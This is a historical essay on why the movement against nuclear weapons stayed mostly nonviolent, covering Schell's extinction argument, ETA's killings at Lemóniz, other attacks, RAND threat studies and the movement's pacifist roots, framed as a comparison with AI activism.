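# Why the Movement Against Nuclear Weapons Stayed Largely Nonviolent, and Whether AI Activism Shares the Reasons

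## The disarmament movement and what it feared

The disarmament movement consists of the campaigns waged worldwide against nuclear weapons since 1945. Physicists, clergy, trade unionists, students and survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have taken part, and their demands have ranged from ending bomb tests to abolishing war. The movement has been small in most years, but it drew in millions of people twice during the Cold War. The first period was from about 1957 to 1963, when the main alarm was over hydrogen bomb tests and their fallout. The second was from about 1979 to 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union were placing new missiles in Europe. Many of those who joined believed that a nuclear war could end civilisation or kill every human being, but very few of them ever hurt anyone.

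### Two peaks of protest

In the talk *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* (2013), Wittner, the movement's leading historian, counts three surges of protest, each larger than the last. The first came in the late 1940s and stayed fairly small. Pacifist groups and some churches condemned the atomic bombings as the mass murder of civilians, while more people feared for the planet. Scientists who had helped build the bomb lobbied for international control of it. In *How to Save the World*, the sociologist David S. Meyer attributes this campaign's decline to the Cold War, because within a few years people in the West feared the Soviet Union more than nuclear war.

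Hydrogen bomb tests brought the protests back on a much larger scale. In Britain, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) organised marches between London and Aldermaston, the site where Britain designed its warheads. Wittner puts the largest at 150,000 people. In the United States, the main body was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which published alarming advertisements and lobbied politicians. A smaller group, the Committee for Non-violent Action, carried out civil disobedience. According to Meyer, the two groups deliberately divided the work to compete less and, their leaders hoped, achieve more. Similar organisations appeared in West Germany, France, Japan, Canada and Australia.

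Protests shrank after 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Many campaigners concluded that the worst was over, while others were tired or turned to opposing the Vietnam War. Meyer thinks fatigue explains less of the decline than people suppose. He argues that protest shrinks when governments start to look capable of managing the problem, whether or not they have solved it, and grows again when experts and officials disagree and the losing side turns to the public.

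Most accounts date the movement's next peak from December 1979, when NATO decided to station American cruise and Pershing II missiles in Western Europe. Wittner (2003), in *The Forgotten Years of the World Nuclear Disarmament Movement, 1975–78*, shows that activists had begun to regroup several years earlier. The missile decision and then Ronald Reagan's election turned that revival into a mass movement. A later essay in The New Republic recalls the mood that Reagan's officials created. Reagan's vice president had called nuclear war "winnable", and an undersecretary responsible for nuclear forces told a journalist in 1981 that with enough shovels to dig shelters "everyone's going to make it".

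The American campaign of these years, the Nuclear Weapons Freeze, adopted the defence analyst Randall Forsberg's proposal that both superpowers simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Western European campaigners aimed to keep the new missiles out. The historian E. P. Thompson and others issued an appeal for European Nuclear Disarmament that opposed the Soviet SS-20 missiles as well as the American ones. CND, the Dutch Interchurch Peace Council, and West Germany's churches and new Green Party brought people onto the streets. Independent groups also formed in East Germany, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union, where the authorities harassed and imprisoned their members.

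Wittner reports nearly a million people at a rally in New York in June 1982 and about five million at demonstrations in the autumn of 1983. His talk has no footnotes, he admires the movement, and crowd estimates vary a great deal depending on who counts, but the scale is not in doubt. EBSCO's reference article *Europeans Demonstrate Against Nuclear Weapons* reports that "millions" gathered in Western Europe in the third week of October 1983 alone. Time's *Nuclear foes would change the course of Europe*, written while one autumn's marches were under way, put the West European total at more than two million so far. Protest declined after 1987, when Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to remove the missiles, and fell sharply once the Cold War ended.

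A separate movement against civilian nuclear power stations grew up in the 1970s. Many people belonged to both movements, and Wittner lists radioactive contamination from power plants among the causes of the disarmament revival. But opponents of a reactor had a building site to occupy, which the police had to hold, and much of the violence that people remember as "anti-nuclear" took place at such sites. Counting the two movements as one makes the disarmament movement look more violent than it was.

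### The belief that humanity could end

The best-known early statement of the movement's fear, *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), came from scientists. On 23 December 1954 the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a BBC talk called "Man's Peril". McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* recounts that the talk led him to seek an authoritative statement of scientific opinion on a war with hydrogen bombs. Albert Einstein and nine others signed the manifesto with Russell. Pugwash, the scientists' organisation that grew out of it, still publishes the text.

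The Russell-Einstein Manifesto argued that the public still pictured nuclear war as the loss of cities, when fallout was the greater danger. If everyone in London, New York and Moscow died, the world might recover within a few centuries. But a bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, exploded near the ground or under water, would send radioactive particles into the upper air, and these would come down over a very wide area as dust or rain. No one knew how far they might spread, but the best authorities agreed that a war with such bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race". The signatories added that no expert called the worst outcome certain, but they had found that "the men who know most are the most gloomy".

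The Russell-Einstein Manifesto urged governments to give up war altogether, because its signatories expected both sides to start making hydrogen bombs as soon as a war broke out, whatever they had promised in peacetime. It offered no advice to citizens whose governments refused. Not all the signatories renounced force in general. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie added a note limiting the renunciation to war "as a means of settling differences between States", which left open whether people might fight for a cause within a state.

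Jonathan Schell, a staff writer at *The New Yorker*, gave a fuller version of the argument at the height of the later protests. His book *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) set out what extinction would mean and why even a small chance of it should govern policy. People still remember the book chiefly as an inspiration for Freeze activists, according to *Today’s debates on climate and species extinction can take inspiration from the nuclear age*, from the Danish research institute DIIS.

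Schell began with the physical evidence. Blast, fire and fallout would kill most people on the targeted continents. Nitric oxide from the explosions would then rise into the stratosphere and destroy much of the ozone layer, and the extra ultraviolet light could scald crops, blind animals and insects, and kill the small organisms on which ocean life depends. He admitted that every step was uncertain. There might be no war, the two sides might not fire everything they had, and the natural world might prove hardier than he feared. He granted that these were reasons to think extinction unlikely.

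He then argued that the low probability did not matter. He wrote that the stake was "humanly speaking, infinite" and that "a fraction of infinity is still infinity", so people had to treat a possible extinction as though they knew it would happen.

Schell compared two imaginary catastrophes to explain why extinction would be so great a loss. In one, a nuclear war kills billions of people, but a few million survive and the population eventually recovers. In the other, a substance released into the environment sterilises everyone but does no other harm, and humanity slowly dies out. The second case isolates a loss that the deaths of living people would otherwise hide, "the cancellation of all future generations of human beings". Schell also argued that things have worth only to beings who can value them, so extinction would remove the source of all human purposes along with the people. In his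 view, no nation could justify risking extinction for the sake of freedom, faith or its own sovereignty, because none of these would outlast humanity.

If extinction is an infinite loss, then any probability of it above zero gives an infinite expected loss. The benefit of an act that lowers that probability by the tiniest amount therefore outweighs any finite harm the act does, including a killing. By the same reasoning, an act that raises the probability by the tiniest amount is infinitely bad. The calculation cannot show which of two precautions is better, and it sets no limit on what a person may do who feels sure that an act will reduce the danger.

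Schell saw this and rejected the conclusion. He wrote that nothing in the teachings of Socrates or Christ, his two models of ethical conduct, would justify "the commission of crimes in order to prevent extinction". Socrates obeyed his own conscience even when it meant death, but claimed no power over anyone else's. Schell also had a political reason. If survival excuses everything, governments will use the same excuse. He thought this had already happened in the 1970s, when the Soviet authorities accused their critics of wrecking détente and Richard Nixon asked Americans to accept his abuses of the Constitution as a minor sacrifice for peace. He concluded that a movement for survival should keep to the ordinary rules of political life, because once it began to break them it would have no place to stop.

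Schell also doubted that there was anyone to attack. Leaders controlled the weapons with the public's permission, at least in the democracies (he acknowledged that nobody could know what the Soviet people wanted). He thought destroying equipment would not help much either. He imagined a world council that ordered the destruction of all nuclear weapons, then of the factories that made them, then of the factories that made those factories, and finally of the blueprints. Within a few decades at most, people could rebuild everything because they would still know the physics. He meant this as an argument for political change over technical fixes, but it applies even more strongly to a handful of saboteurs. He asked his readers only to phone a friend, meet with others in their community, and press for a freeze and then for deep cuts.

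These replies are not equally strong. The appeal to Socrates and Christ will move only people who already accept that some acts are wrong whatever they prevent. The claim that there is no enemy depends on democracy, as Schell half conceded. The warning about broken rules is harder to dismiss, since it should trouble even a reader who cares only about survival. We can't assume that the marchers shared Schell's reasons, or even that they all feared extinction. Meyer stresses that the movement was a coalition with differing aims. Some opponents of anti-missile defences, for instance, hoped to keep nuclear deterrence working, while others wanted to get rid of the weapons.

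### Kinds of protest and the word "violence"

Protest acts can be roughly ranked by the harm they do. The least harmful is legal protest, such as marches, petitions, sermons, lobbying and referendums. Next come trespass and blockade, in which people break the law or get in the way but damage nothing. Property damage is more harmful, followed by injury to people and then killing.

Meyer's list of the movement's tactics falls almost entirely on the lower part of this ladder. Campaigners wrote songs, held prayer vigils, testified before Congress and endorsed candidates. Some refused to pay taxes, stayed on the street during civil defence drills, chained themselves to fences or blocked railway tracks. Albert Bigelow set out to sail into a nuclear testing area, and a few campaigners hammered on the nose cones of missiles. The one clear exception is the protester who held the Washington Monument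 hostage, which amounted to a threat of force.

Violence here means force that injures or kills people, or is intended to. This report treats property damage separately because writers on the movement disagree about whether it is violent, and the definition is not meant to settle that. Meyer refers to violent action "against property as well as persons". Nepstad, in *Religion and War Resistance in the Plowshares Movement*, uses the phrase "radical nonviolence" for the Plowshares activists, mostly religious pacifists who enter military sites, damage weapons with household hammers and wait for the police. Separating property damage makes little difference to the totals, since Nepstad counted only about 200 people in nearly 80 Plowshares actions between 1980 and the writing of her book.

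### Why the restraint is puzzling

Many people in the disarmament movement thought that the survival of the species was at stake and that time was short, and they could name the laboratories, bases and officials responsible. People have killed one another over borders, wages and religious doctrine, and the threat of extinction could seem to justify extreme measures more than any of these. Yet nearly all of them marched, signed petitions, voted or sat in the road. Their reasons for staying nonviolent are relevant today because some of those who protest against advanced artificial intelligence also fear human extinction.

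The movement's nonviolence is less puzzling given that believing nuclear war could end humanity does not by itself lead someone to attack anyone. A person must also believe that the attack would make war less likely, that no moral rule forbids it, and that they are the one who must act. They may also need companions who will help or at least not interfere. The rival explanations differ over which of these was missing.

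The moral explanation is that pacifists and churches shaped the movement, and that they thought it wrong to harm people whatever the result. Other writers emphasise organisation, arguing that training, agreed rules and small groups whose members answered to one another restrained angry or reckless people. A more political explanation is that campaigners stayed peaceful because they could achieve more through elections, sympathetic legislators and public opinion than through violence. Fear of nuclear war, however widespread, may also have moved so few people to act that hardly anyone was likely to do something extreme.

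## How much violence there was

Explanations of the disarmament movement's restraint assume that it was peaceful. That assumption needs checking, because some bombings and killings were connected to nuclear weapons or nuclear power. In Spain, the Basque separatist group ETA killed five people during a campaign against a nuclear power station. In 1982, a bomb injured people at a Canadian factory that made parts for cruise missiles, rockets hit an unfinished reactor in France, and a man threatened to blow up the Washington Monument. Left-wing guerrillas in West Germany murdered a Siemens executive in 1986, and Italian anarchists shot the head of a reactor company in 2012. Police also fought demonstrators for hours at several reactor sites.

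The relevance of these attacks depends on who carried them out. If disarmament campaigners who feared extinction had been responsible, there would be much less restraint to explain. An attack by an armed group that was already killing for another cause is mostly evidence about that group.

### The killings at Lemóniz

The deadliest campaign took place in the Basque Country, in northern Spain. In 1972, under Franco's dictatorship, the electricity company Iberduero started building a nuclear power station at Lemóniz, on the coast near Bilbao. It also planned stations at three other sites in the region. The company had not met the conditions of its local permit, and many people feared an accident so close to a big city.

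Opposition began peacefully, and at one of the other sites, Deba, it succeeded. Serra Riera (2026), in *La central nuclear de Lemoiz y la formación del ecologismo vasco (1972-1987)*, describes how residents collected signatures and gave lectures until the town council and then the provincial council opposed the plan. Iberduero withdrew it in 1976. That May, local associations and experts set up a commission to stop Lemóniz by legal means. More than 30,000 people marched near the site in August, and at least 150,000 marched in Bilbao the following July. Anti-nuclear committees then formed in towns and neighbourhoods to organise street protests. They made decisions in open assemblies, and they also held collective blackouts and refused to pay their electricity bills.

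ETA, which wanted an independent Basque state, had been killing policemen and officials since 1968. It had no long-standing objection to nuclear power. In *El abrazo del oso*, which draws on interviews with 16 leading anti-nuclear activists, López Romo (2025) points out that an ETA policy book of 1960 had recommended atomic energy to make the Basque Country self-sufficient. ETA's first bomb at the Lemóniz plant went off in June 1977 and did little damage. In December, ETA members attacked the Civil Guard post there, and one of the attackers, David Álvarez, died of his wounds.

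On 17 March 1978 an ETA bomb in the reactor building killed two workers, Alberto Negro and Andrés Guerra. It injured two more, according to Eusko Ikaskuntza's *Lemoniz Nuclear Power Plant*. Another bomb killed a third worker, Ángel Baños, in June 1979. ETA had given warnings and regarded the three deaths as unintended.

ETA then began to kill deliberately. At the end of January 1981 it kidnapped José María Ryan, the plant's chief engineer, and gave the authorities a week to demolish the plant. ETA usually demanded money for its hostages and released most of them once it was paid (Armstrong 2015, *An Eye for an Eye*), but no one could have demolished a nearly finished power plant in a week. Ryan's wife appealed for his life and thousands of people marched in Bilbao for his release, but ETA shot him on 6 February.

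Iberduero suspended work, and threats drove employees from their jobs. In March 1982 the company and the Spanish and Basque governments agreed that a Basque public body would manage the plant. The Christian Science Monitor's *Spanish nuclear power plant short-circuited by Basque terrorists* reported that ETA killed Ángel Pascual, Ryan's successor, on 5 May, the day that body was formally created. Pascual had received three letters telling him to leave his post. His son was shot in the hand trying to protect him. A month later a bomb at Iberduero premises in Rentería maimed a child, Alberto Muñagorri.

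Most of the attacks were on property, though estimates of their number vary with what people count. López Romo counts 246 attacks by ETA's main branch between 1977 and 1982, most of them on substations and pylons, with five people killed and 14 injured. In Arovite's *Timeline of terrorism in the Basque Country (1968-2011)*, historians of ETA put the total at 300 for both branches up to 1984. Just after Pascual's death, The Christian Science Monitor mentioned nearly 100 bombings of Iberduero's installations.

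Ryan's murder turned much of Basque society against ETA for a time. Eusko Ikaskuntza describes the general strike that followed as the first against ETA. Armstrong, relying on a Bilbao newspaper, reports 100,000 demonstrators in that city, 60,000 in San Sebastián and 40,000 in Vitoria. A week after the murder an ETA prisoner, José Arregui, died after police tortured him, and huge crowds protested again, this time against the government.

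The anti-nuclear committees did not join the protests against ETA. López Romo found no case of any of the movement's main organisations publicly criticising the group. Two days before Ryan died, the committees in the province of Biscay published an article mocking Iberduero's concern for him. They also placed death notices in the press for ETA members killed by their own bombs. After Ryan's murder, the commission that had started the campaign said it had not been formed to fight ETA. Activists lamented the deaths in private but usually blamed the company. Koldo Unceta, then a committee member, told López Romo that he and his colleagues had been scared and paralysed.

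ETA's violence split the movement against the Lemóniz nuclear plant. Activists who proposed a referendum or questioned the killings were booed at assemblies. José Ramón Recalde, a lawyer for the commission, pulled away after Ryan's death, saying that ETA polluted far more than any power station. Javier Olaverri, a member of the Basque parliament who opposed the plant, complained that anti-nuclear campaigners had never been in a worse position to defend their ideas. Others left quietly, and most of the largest demonstrations took place before 1980. Sabino Ormazabal, another activist, recalled that the argument had shifted from whether to build Lemóniz to whether to support ETA.

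To measure how far support for ETA had spread, López Romo collected reports of 84 anti-nuclear demonstrations between 1976 and 1982 and found usable information on chanting for 71 of those in the Spanish provinces. At 41 of them, some of the crowd chanted in support of ETA or its bombs. This count is an uncertain measure of support, because a few dozen people chanting were enough for a march of thousands to be included, and López Romo's main source was *Egin*, the newspaper closest to ETA. Some marchers tried to drown out the chants. In 22 of 81 cases, demonstrators put up barricades, damaged property or fought the police.

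The people who marched against Lemóniz were mainly part of the anti-nuclear-power movement, and most of them did not fear human extinction. Serra Riera describes a survey of at least 60 people on a protest march in 1979, in which the survival of humanity came up alongside capitalism, militarism and Basque independence. Fear for the survival of the Basque nation was much more common. "Euskadi or Lemóniz" was a popular slogan ("Euskadi" is the Basque name for the Basque Country), and José Allende, a leading member of the commission, explained that an accident could mean the end of the Basques as a people.

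Iñaki Gil de San Vicente, one of López Romo's interviewees, used this kind of fear to defend killing. He belonged to both the anti-nuclear committees and the radical nationalist left. In 2009 he contrasted a "necessary lesser evil", meaning ETA's attacks, with the "absolute greater evil" of a nuclear accident whose effects would last for thousands of years. Schell feared this reasoning when he refused to let survival excuse crimes, and Gil de San Vicente's example shows that people drawn to a movement against catastrophe can adopt it. But he was looking back after almost thirty years and defending an organisation he already supported. ETA had killed for nine years before its first attack at Lemóniz, and the five Lemóniz deaths were a small part of the 340 killings by ETA and allied groups between 1976 and 1982.

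It is harder to say whether the killings closed the plant. Gil de San Vicente called Lemóniz a strategic victory. Recalde also thought that ETA had closed it, though he refused to accept that a good result could justify murder. The Socialist Party won the Spanish election of October 1982 after promising a moratorium on new nuclear power stations, and the moratorium also stopped reactors far from the Basque Country. But in late 1980 many people had expected Lemóniz to start up soon, and without the murders it might have been running before the Socialists took office, so ETA probably did affect the outcome. At Deba, however, opponents stopped a plant without hurting anyone, though construction there had not started.

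López Romo gives two main reasons why this happened in the Basque Country and not around other European reactors. First, radical nationalists responded to the arrival of democracy by escalating an armed campaign, which ETA had designed to provoke the Spanish police into overreacting. Second, the police often did overreact. Without an armed group already looking for popular causes, no one would have turned a dispute over a power station into a series of murders.

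### Attacks elsewhere

The bombing of Litton Systems in Toronto is harder to separate from the disarmament movement. Litton made guidance equipment for cruise missiles, and peace groups had been protesting nonviolently at its plant. In October 1982 a bomb exploded there earlier than planned and injured several people. A small Canadian anarchist group called Direct Action, which had already bombed an electricity project in British Columbia, claimed responsibility and expressed regret for the injuries. It described the attack as a defence of all life on Earth against nuclear war, but also condemned Western civilisation more broadly. Its members were radicals from the same protest culture as the peace campaigners, but they acted in secret and outside the campaign at the plant. The bombing counts as violence by the definition used here because people were hurt, even though the bombers had intended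 to destroy property.

Norman Mayer, the protester in Meyer's account who held the Washington Monument hostage, was closer to an ordinary disarmament campaigner. He had spent years handing out leaflets on the nuclear danger, and fear of nuclear war was plainly his motive, but he had no organisation behind him. In December 1982 Mayer, aged 66, parked a van beside the monument, said it was full of explosives, and demanded a national debate on nuclear weapons. After about ten hours he drove away and the police shot him dead. The van held no explosives, and no one else died.

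The other attacks had less to do with nuclear weapons. In January 1982 a small group fired rockets at the Superphénix, a reactor under construction at Creys-Malville in south-east France. No one was hurt, and the reactor did not yet contain fuel. Chaïm Nissim, who had since sat in Geneva's cantonal parliament for the Greens, admitted in 2003 that he had taken part. He came from the movement against nuclear power, which makes this the clearest case of its activists using weapons of war, though they aimed at a building.

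The Red Army Faction, a West German communist group that had been killing people since 1971, murdered Karl Heinz Beckurts, the head of research at Siemens, and his driver, Eckhard Groppler, in July 1986. The killers cited Beckurts's role in nuclear power and in American missile-defence research, but they saw him above all as a representative of capitalism and its military alliance. In May 2012 two Italian anarchists wounded Roberto Adinolfi, the head of the reactor company Ansaldo Nucleare, in Genoa. They warned that a disaster like Fukushima would eventually strike Europe. The Cold War had been over for more than twenty years, and the attackers were hostile to the state and to industrial technology in general.

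| Attack | Who acted | Target | People killed or injured by the attackers | Link to the disarmament movement | Main motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemóniz, 1977–82 | ETA | Power station and its staff | 5 killed, 14 injured | None; some support among opponents of the station | Basque independence |
| Superphénix, 1982 | Small group of activists | Unfinished reactor | None | Indirect, through the anti-nuclear-power movement | Opposition to the reactor |
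| Litton, 1982 | Direct Action | Maker of missile parts | Several injured | Same radical milieu, but a separate secret group | Nuclear war, within a wider anarchist programme |
| Washington Monument, 1982 | Norman Mayer, alone | National monument | None | Independent campaigner | Fear of nuclear war |
| Beckurts, 1986 | Red Army Faction | Siemens executive | 2 killed | None | Communist revolution |
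| Adinolfi, 2012 | Two anarchists | Head of a reactor company | 1 injured | None | Anarchism and fear of a reactor accident |

Fear of a war that could end humanity was a stated motive in only two of these cases, Litton and the Washington Monument, and neither Direct Action nor Mayer killed anyone. The attackers killed seven people, all in attacks by groups that had already been killing for other reasons. This list covers only attacks that became famous and leaves out smaller incidents, such as a fight at a blockade or a guard hurt in a scuffle. Famous cases are the most likely to include deaths, so a search for smaller incidents would probably add more injuries than killings.

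Mass fights between protesters and police took place mainly at reactor sites. The two sides clashed repeatedly from 1976 at Brokdorf, on the Elbe north-west of Hamburg. About 100,000 people came in February 1981 despite a ban on the march. Most walked peacefully across the fields, but a minority attacked police lines, and people on both sides were injured. Protesters and police had also fought in July 1977 at Creys-Malville, the site where the rockets later struck. Most disarmament marches, by contrast, ended at a park or a square, where there was no building site to fight over.

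### Deaths caused by police and governments

Some of the deaths people associate with nuclear protest were of protesters. At Creys-Malville in 1977, a police grenade killed Vital Michalon, a young physics teacher, in a crowd of tens of thousands. Others, including a policeman, lost hands or feet to grenades that day.

Gladys del Estal, a 23-year-old from an environmental group in San Sebastián, died at Tudela on 3 June 1979. She had gone to an authorised festival against nuclear power and was helping to block a bridge in a sit-down protest against the police's earlier use of smoke canisters and rubber bullets. According to the court judgment that López Romo cites, a civil guard pushed or struck her with his loaded sub-machine gun to make her get up, and it fired into the back of her head. The judges recorded no provocation or violence by the protesters. They convicted the guard of reckless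 negligence and sentenced him to 18 months. Serra Riera calls the killing murder. Her death set off a general strike across the Basque Country and Navarre.

Her death was part of a wider pattern in Spanish policing. Between 1975 and 1982, 38 people died when police broke up demonstrations in Spain, half of them in the Basque Country and Navarre. At anti-nuclear demonstrations, though, the police were usually restrained. López Romo found that they charged or used riot equipment in 19 of 72 cases, and much more often when people were chanting in support of ETA. There were serious exceptions even late in the campaign. Serra Riera reports that in August 1981 police fired live ammunition at a march to Lemóniz and wounded eight people.

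A government was also responsible for the best-known death connected with protests against nuclear weapons. In July 1985 French secret agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour. Greenpeace had been preparing to protest against French nuclear tests in the Pacific. Fernando Pereira, a photographer on board, drowned.

These deaths make the movement's record more remarkable. Police killings are a well-known reason for protest movements to form armed wings, and ETA exploited this kind of grievance. After Michalon's death, the French movement against nuclear power did not form a group that killed policemen, and no one avenged Pereira. People in these campaigns were both afraid and angry, so an explanation of their restraint has to account for why fear and anger together so rarely led to an attack on a person.

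### What American analysts expected

The American government worried that anti-nuclear protest would turn violent, and for several years it paid researchers to study the risk. RAND, a research organisation that often worked for the US military, published *Motivations and Possible Actions of Potential Criminal Adversaries of US Nuclear Programs* (Bass, Jenkins and colleagues, 1980). To identify possible attackers, the researchers studied past crimes involving nuclear facilities and comparable crimes elsewhere, such as arson and terrorist raids. They concluded that defenders of nuclear sites should expect "antinuclear extremists" who might interfere with a plant's operation. They also thought that political terrorists might sabotage a facility to win over opponents of nuclear power or weapons. ETA had already been doing something like this at Lemóniz for three years.

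*Terrorism in the United States and the Potential Threat to Nuclear Facilities* (Hoffman, 1986), written for the Department of Energy, reported that no terrorist group in the United States had ever attacked a nuclear weapons facility. Hoffman knew of only one threat, in April 1984, when a previously unknown "Radical Nuclear Group" called for terrorist violence against such sites. He thought the most likely attackers were Islamic extremists, right-wing and left-wing terrorists, and Puerto Rican separatists, with Jewish, Cuban, Armenian and anti-abortion militants less likely. He considered groups working for a foreign government more dangerous than any of these, because they had more resources and less reason to worry about public opinion.

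Anti-nuclear activists are missing from that list, but their absence is weaker evidence of nonviolence than it seems. RAND assigned protest, sabotage and malicious mischief to a companion study, so Hoffman mainly focused on established terrorist groups. The United States also had little terrorism of any kind. The FBI recorded no more than 51 incidents in any year from 1980 to 1984, and only 13 in 1984. With so few attacks overall, there would probably have been few against nuclear sites whatever protesters believed.

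Two years later, in *The potential terrorist threat to commercial nuclear facilities*, Hoffman (1988) told a congressional subcommittee that a threat to American nuclear sites would most likely come from right-wing extremists, though he judged the chance small for the time being. His main reasons for singling them out in the earlier report had been the weapons, training and willingness to kill of the new white-supremacist groups, and he also mentioned their apocalyptic view of the future. RAND's *Recent trends and future prospects of terrorism in the United States* also lists an apocalyptic outlook among the factors that made such groups the likeliest to attempt nuclear terrorism. Disarmament campaigners also thought the world might be about to end, but they were trying to prevent it, while the survivalists stockpiled guns for the collapse.

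RAND also studied the protesters themselves. *Trends in Anti-Nuclear Protests in the United States, 1984-1987* (Ondaatje, 1989) found that arrests at American anti-nuclear protests rose steadily over those years as more people became willing to go to prison, and that organisers sometimes struggled to control large and varied crowds. Ondaatje took this as a possible sign of growing militancy. But she also found that the number of crimes involving the destruction of property at nuclear facilities had stayed the same since 1984, even though many more people were breaking the law. Gail Keefe, a criminal-justice student, had described the 1980s as a more aggressive era of protest in her master's thesis, *The Existence of Violence in Nonviolent Protest Groups*, but she thought the peace movement might still be the largest nonviolent protest movement in the world.

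Ondaatje gave several reasons why the extra militancy might not lead to terrorism. One was that organisers usually screened, trained and supervised the people who took part in civil disobedience. Another was that sabotage at a nuclear site could cause the disaster the protesters feared. This would discourage attacks on a working reactor or a store of warheads, but not on the people who designed, ordered or paid for them, since shooting a weapons scientist would release no radiation. Campaigners who had thought of doing so would have needed another reason to hold back.

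## The view that pacifist conviction kept it peaceful

A campaigner who thinks killing is wrong has a reason not to shoot a weapons scientist, whether or not it would help. Many of those who started the protests against nuclear weapons were pacifists, who refuse to take part in any war, and some had gone to prison for refusing. According to the pacifist explanation, they chose the movement's methods and wrote its first rules, and millions of later marchers who had no objection to armies took up a form of protest that already ruled out hurting anyone.

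### From conscientious objectors to the Aldermaston march

The Quakers, a Christian group founded in seventeenth-century England, kept pacifism alive for three centuries. In 1661 they declared that they would never fight with weapons, "neither for the Kingdom of Christ nor for the kingdoms of this world", which ruled out killing even for their faith. Walter, an anarchist who took part in the British sit-downs, traced the protests of his day back to the Quakers in his essay *Direct Action and the New Pacifism* (1962). He pointed out that most of the men who resisted conscription in the First World War were Quakers or socialists, and that about 6,000 went to prison. He thought people needed political feeling to protest in public and something like religious feeling to bear the punishment.

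Refusing to fight had not stopped either world war. The Peace Pledge Union had over 100,000 members by 1939, all pledged to renounce war, but thousands broke the pledge when war came. Some of those who kept it wanted a more active method and found one in Gandhi's campaigns in South Africa and India. Gandhi called his method *satyagraha*, roughly "holding on to truth". People who practise it openly resist an injustice, refuse to hate or injure their opponents, and accept the beatings and prison terms that follow. Their suffering is supposed to wake the opponent's conscience. Richard Gregg, an American follower of Gandhi, compared it to ju-jitsu, because an attacker who meets no blows loses his moral balance. If this is right, hitting back weakens a protest because it gives the attacker an excuse.

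In Britain, members of the Peace Pledge Union formed a group called Operation Gandhi. On 11 January 1952 seven women and four men from the group sat down outside the War Office in London, and each was fined 30 shillings. That April the group demonstrated at Aldermaston, six years before the famous march. Hugh Brock, one of its leading members, was a conscientious objector who had served six months in prison in 1941. He later edited the pacifist weekly *Peace News*.

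The hydrogen bomb tests gave these few people an audience. In 1957 Harold Steele, who had opposed conscription in the First World War, planned to sail into the British test area at Christmas Island. He never got there, but his supporters' committee led to the Direct Action Committee Against Nuclear War, which Brock helped to found. According to The Spectator (1963), Brock suggested that fifty or sixty people might walk from Trafalgar Square to Aldermaston over Easter 1958. The committee had little more than £100 left over from Steele's voyage, and the plan stalled for a month until Pat Arrowsmith took over the organising from the *Peace News* offices. Thousands of people came. Gerald Holtom designed a symbol for the march that is now used worldwide as the peace sign.

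Pacifists also helped to build the American movement. In February 1946 a group of them founded the Committee for Nonviolent Revolution in Chicago. Many had spent the war in prison or in work camps for conscientious objectors, and they found older pacifist organisations such as the largely secular War Resisters League too cautious. One of them, the Quaker Lawrence Scott, later helped to start the Committee for Non-Violent Action. Albert Bigelow, a former naval officer who had become a Quaker, tried to sail into the American test area. The Quakers' American Friends Service Committee was among the groups that backed Randall Forsberg's 1980 call for a nuclear freeze.

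Pacifists therefore helped start the protests of both peaks, as they had helped start the smaller campaign of the late 1940s. Walter had an interest in crediting his own wing of the movement, but Taylor's *Against the Bomb* (1988), a history of the British campaign written from a Marxist and New Left position, also describes the Direct Action Committee's outlook as Gandhian pacifism. It treats the committee as part of the movement's radical wing, separate from CND's mainstream.

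### Would killing have contradicted the cause?

Pacifists also argued, to people who did not share their faith, that a movement against mass killing contradicts itself if it kills. Walter thought the Left had made this mistake for generations, opposing wars between countries while accepting war between classes. Since he defined war as organised mass violence, he concluded that "no one who deliberately uses violence really opposes war".

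Gandhi made a related argument, that the methods people use determine what they end up with. Melissa Jameson, a director of the War Resisters League, repeated it in *The Parameters of Nonviolent Action*, a set of short essays from about 2001 by Daniel Berrigan, Kadd Stephens and others. She wrote that people who want a nonviolent society should act as they would in that society. This is partly a prediction that a movement that wins by killing will have taught some members to kill and keep secrets, and that they may not stop once it has won.

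The charge of contradiction works only against people who object to the bomb because it kills. Many people object for narrower reasons, for example that the bomb can't spare civilians, or that no cause could justify so many deaths. They can condemn Hiroshima and defend an assassination without contradicting themselves. Walter saw this and complained that CND's supporters seemed to accept killing as long as nobody killed too many people at once. The charge is even weaker against people who think, as Schell did, that the special evil of nuclear war is the end of humanity, because they can't treat a single murder as a small case of the same thing.

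In the same set of essays, David McReynolds of the War Resisters League asked whether, if he had a gun and saw a man about to machine-gun a roomful of people, it would be more nonviolent to shoot him. McReynolds thought such questions led nowhere, and wondered what a pacifist was doing with a gun in the first place. His reply avoids the moral question, but it shows how conviction can work in practice. Committed pacifists do not collect weapons, look for accomplices or study an official's route to work, so they seldom face such a choice.

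Another contributor, the student activist Lelia Spears, at first defended destroying weapons, comparing it to stopping a runaway train heading for her family. Her father asked whether she would also accept property damage by opponents of abortion, who think they are saving lives too. She would not, and decided to judge each case separately. Her father's question is harder to avoid than the charge of contradiction, because it also applies to people who accept some killing. A campaigner who claims the right to use force against a catastrophe that others do not recognise has to explain why equally sincere people with other fears may not do the same.

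### Principle or method: the Committee of 100

Members of Britain's Committee of 100 disagreed about whether nonviolence was a matter of principle. The Direct Action Committee had drawn few people to its protests. Walter counted fewer than 50 arrests at its North Pickenham missile base sit-down in December 1958 and fewer than 90 at Harrington in January 1960. In October 1960 a hundred public figures and activists launched the Committee of 100 to organise civil disobedience by thousands. Russell resigned as president of CND, whose chairman opposed unlawful protest, and became president of the Committee of 100. Michael Randle of the Direct Action Committee became the new committee's secretary.

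The pacifists from the Direct Action Committee wanted each protest to be a small example of a society without violence. Like many of the anarchists, Ralph Schoenman, the young American who had brought Russell the idea, hoped for something closer to an unarmed insurrection that would force the government to give up the bomb. Russell mainly wanted publicity. In its history of the campaign, CND quotes him as saying that he had no view in principle for or against civil disobedience and that it was "purely a practical question".

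Russell was talking about breaking the law, not hurting people. But he also thought nonviolence works only against people with "certain virtues," as he put it in *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*. The British could not bring themselves to run over Indians who lay down on railway lines, but he believed the Nazis would have had no scruples about it. By this reasoning, nonviolence was right for Britain in 1961 because British ministers and policemen would hesitate to kill people sitting in a road.

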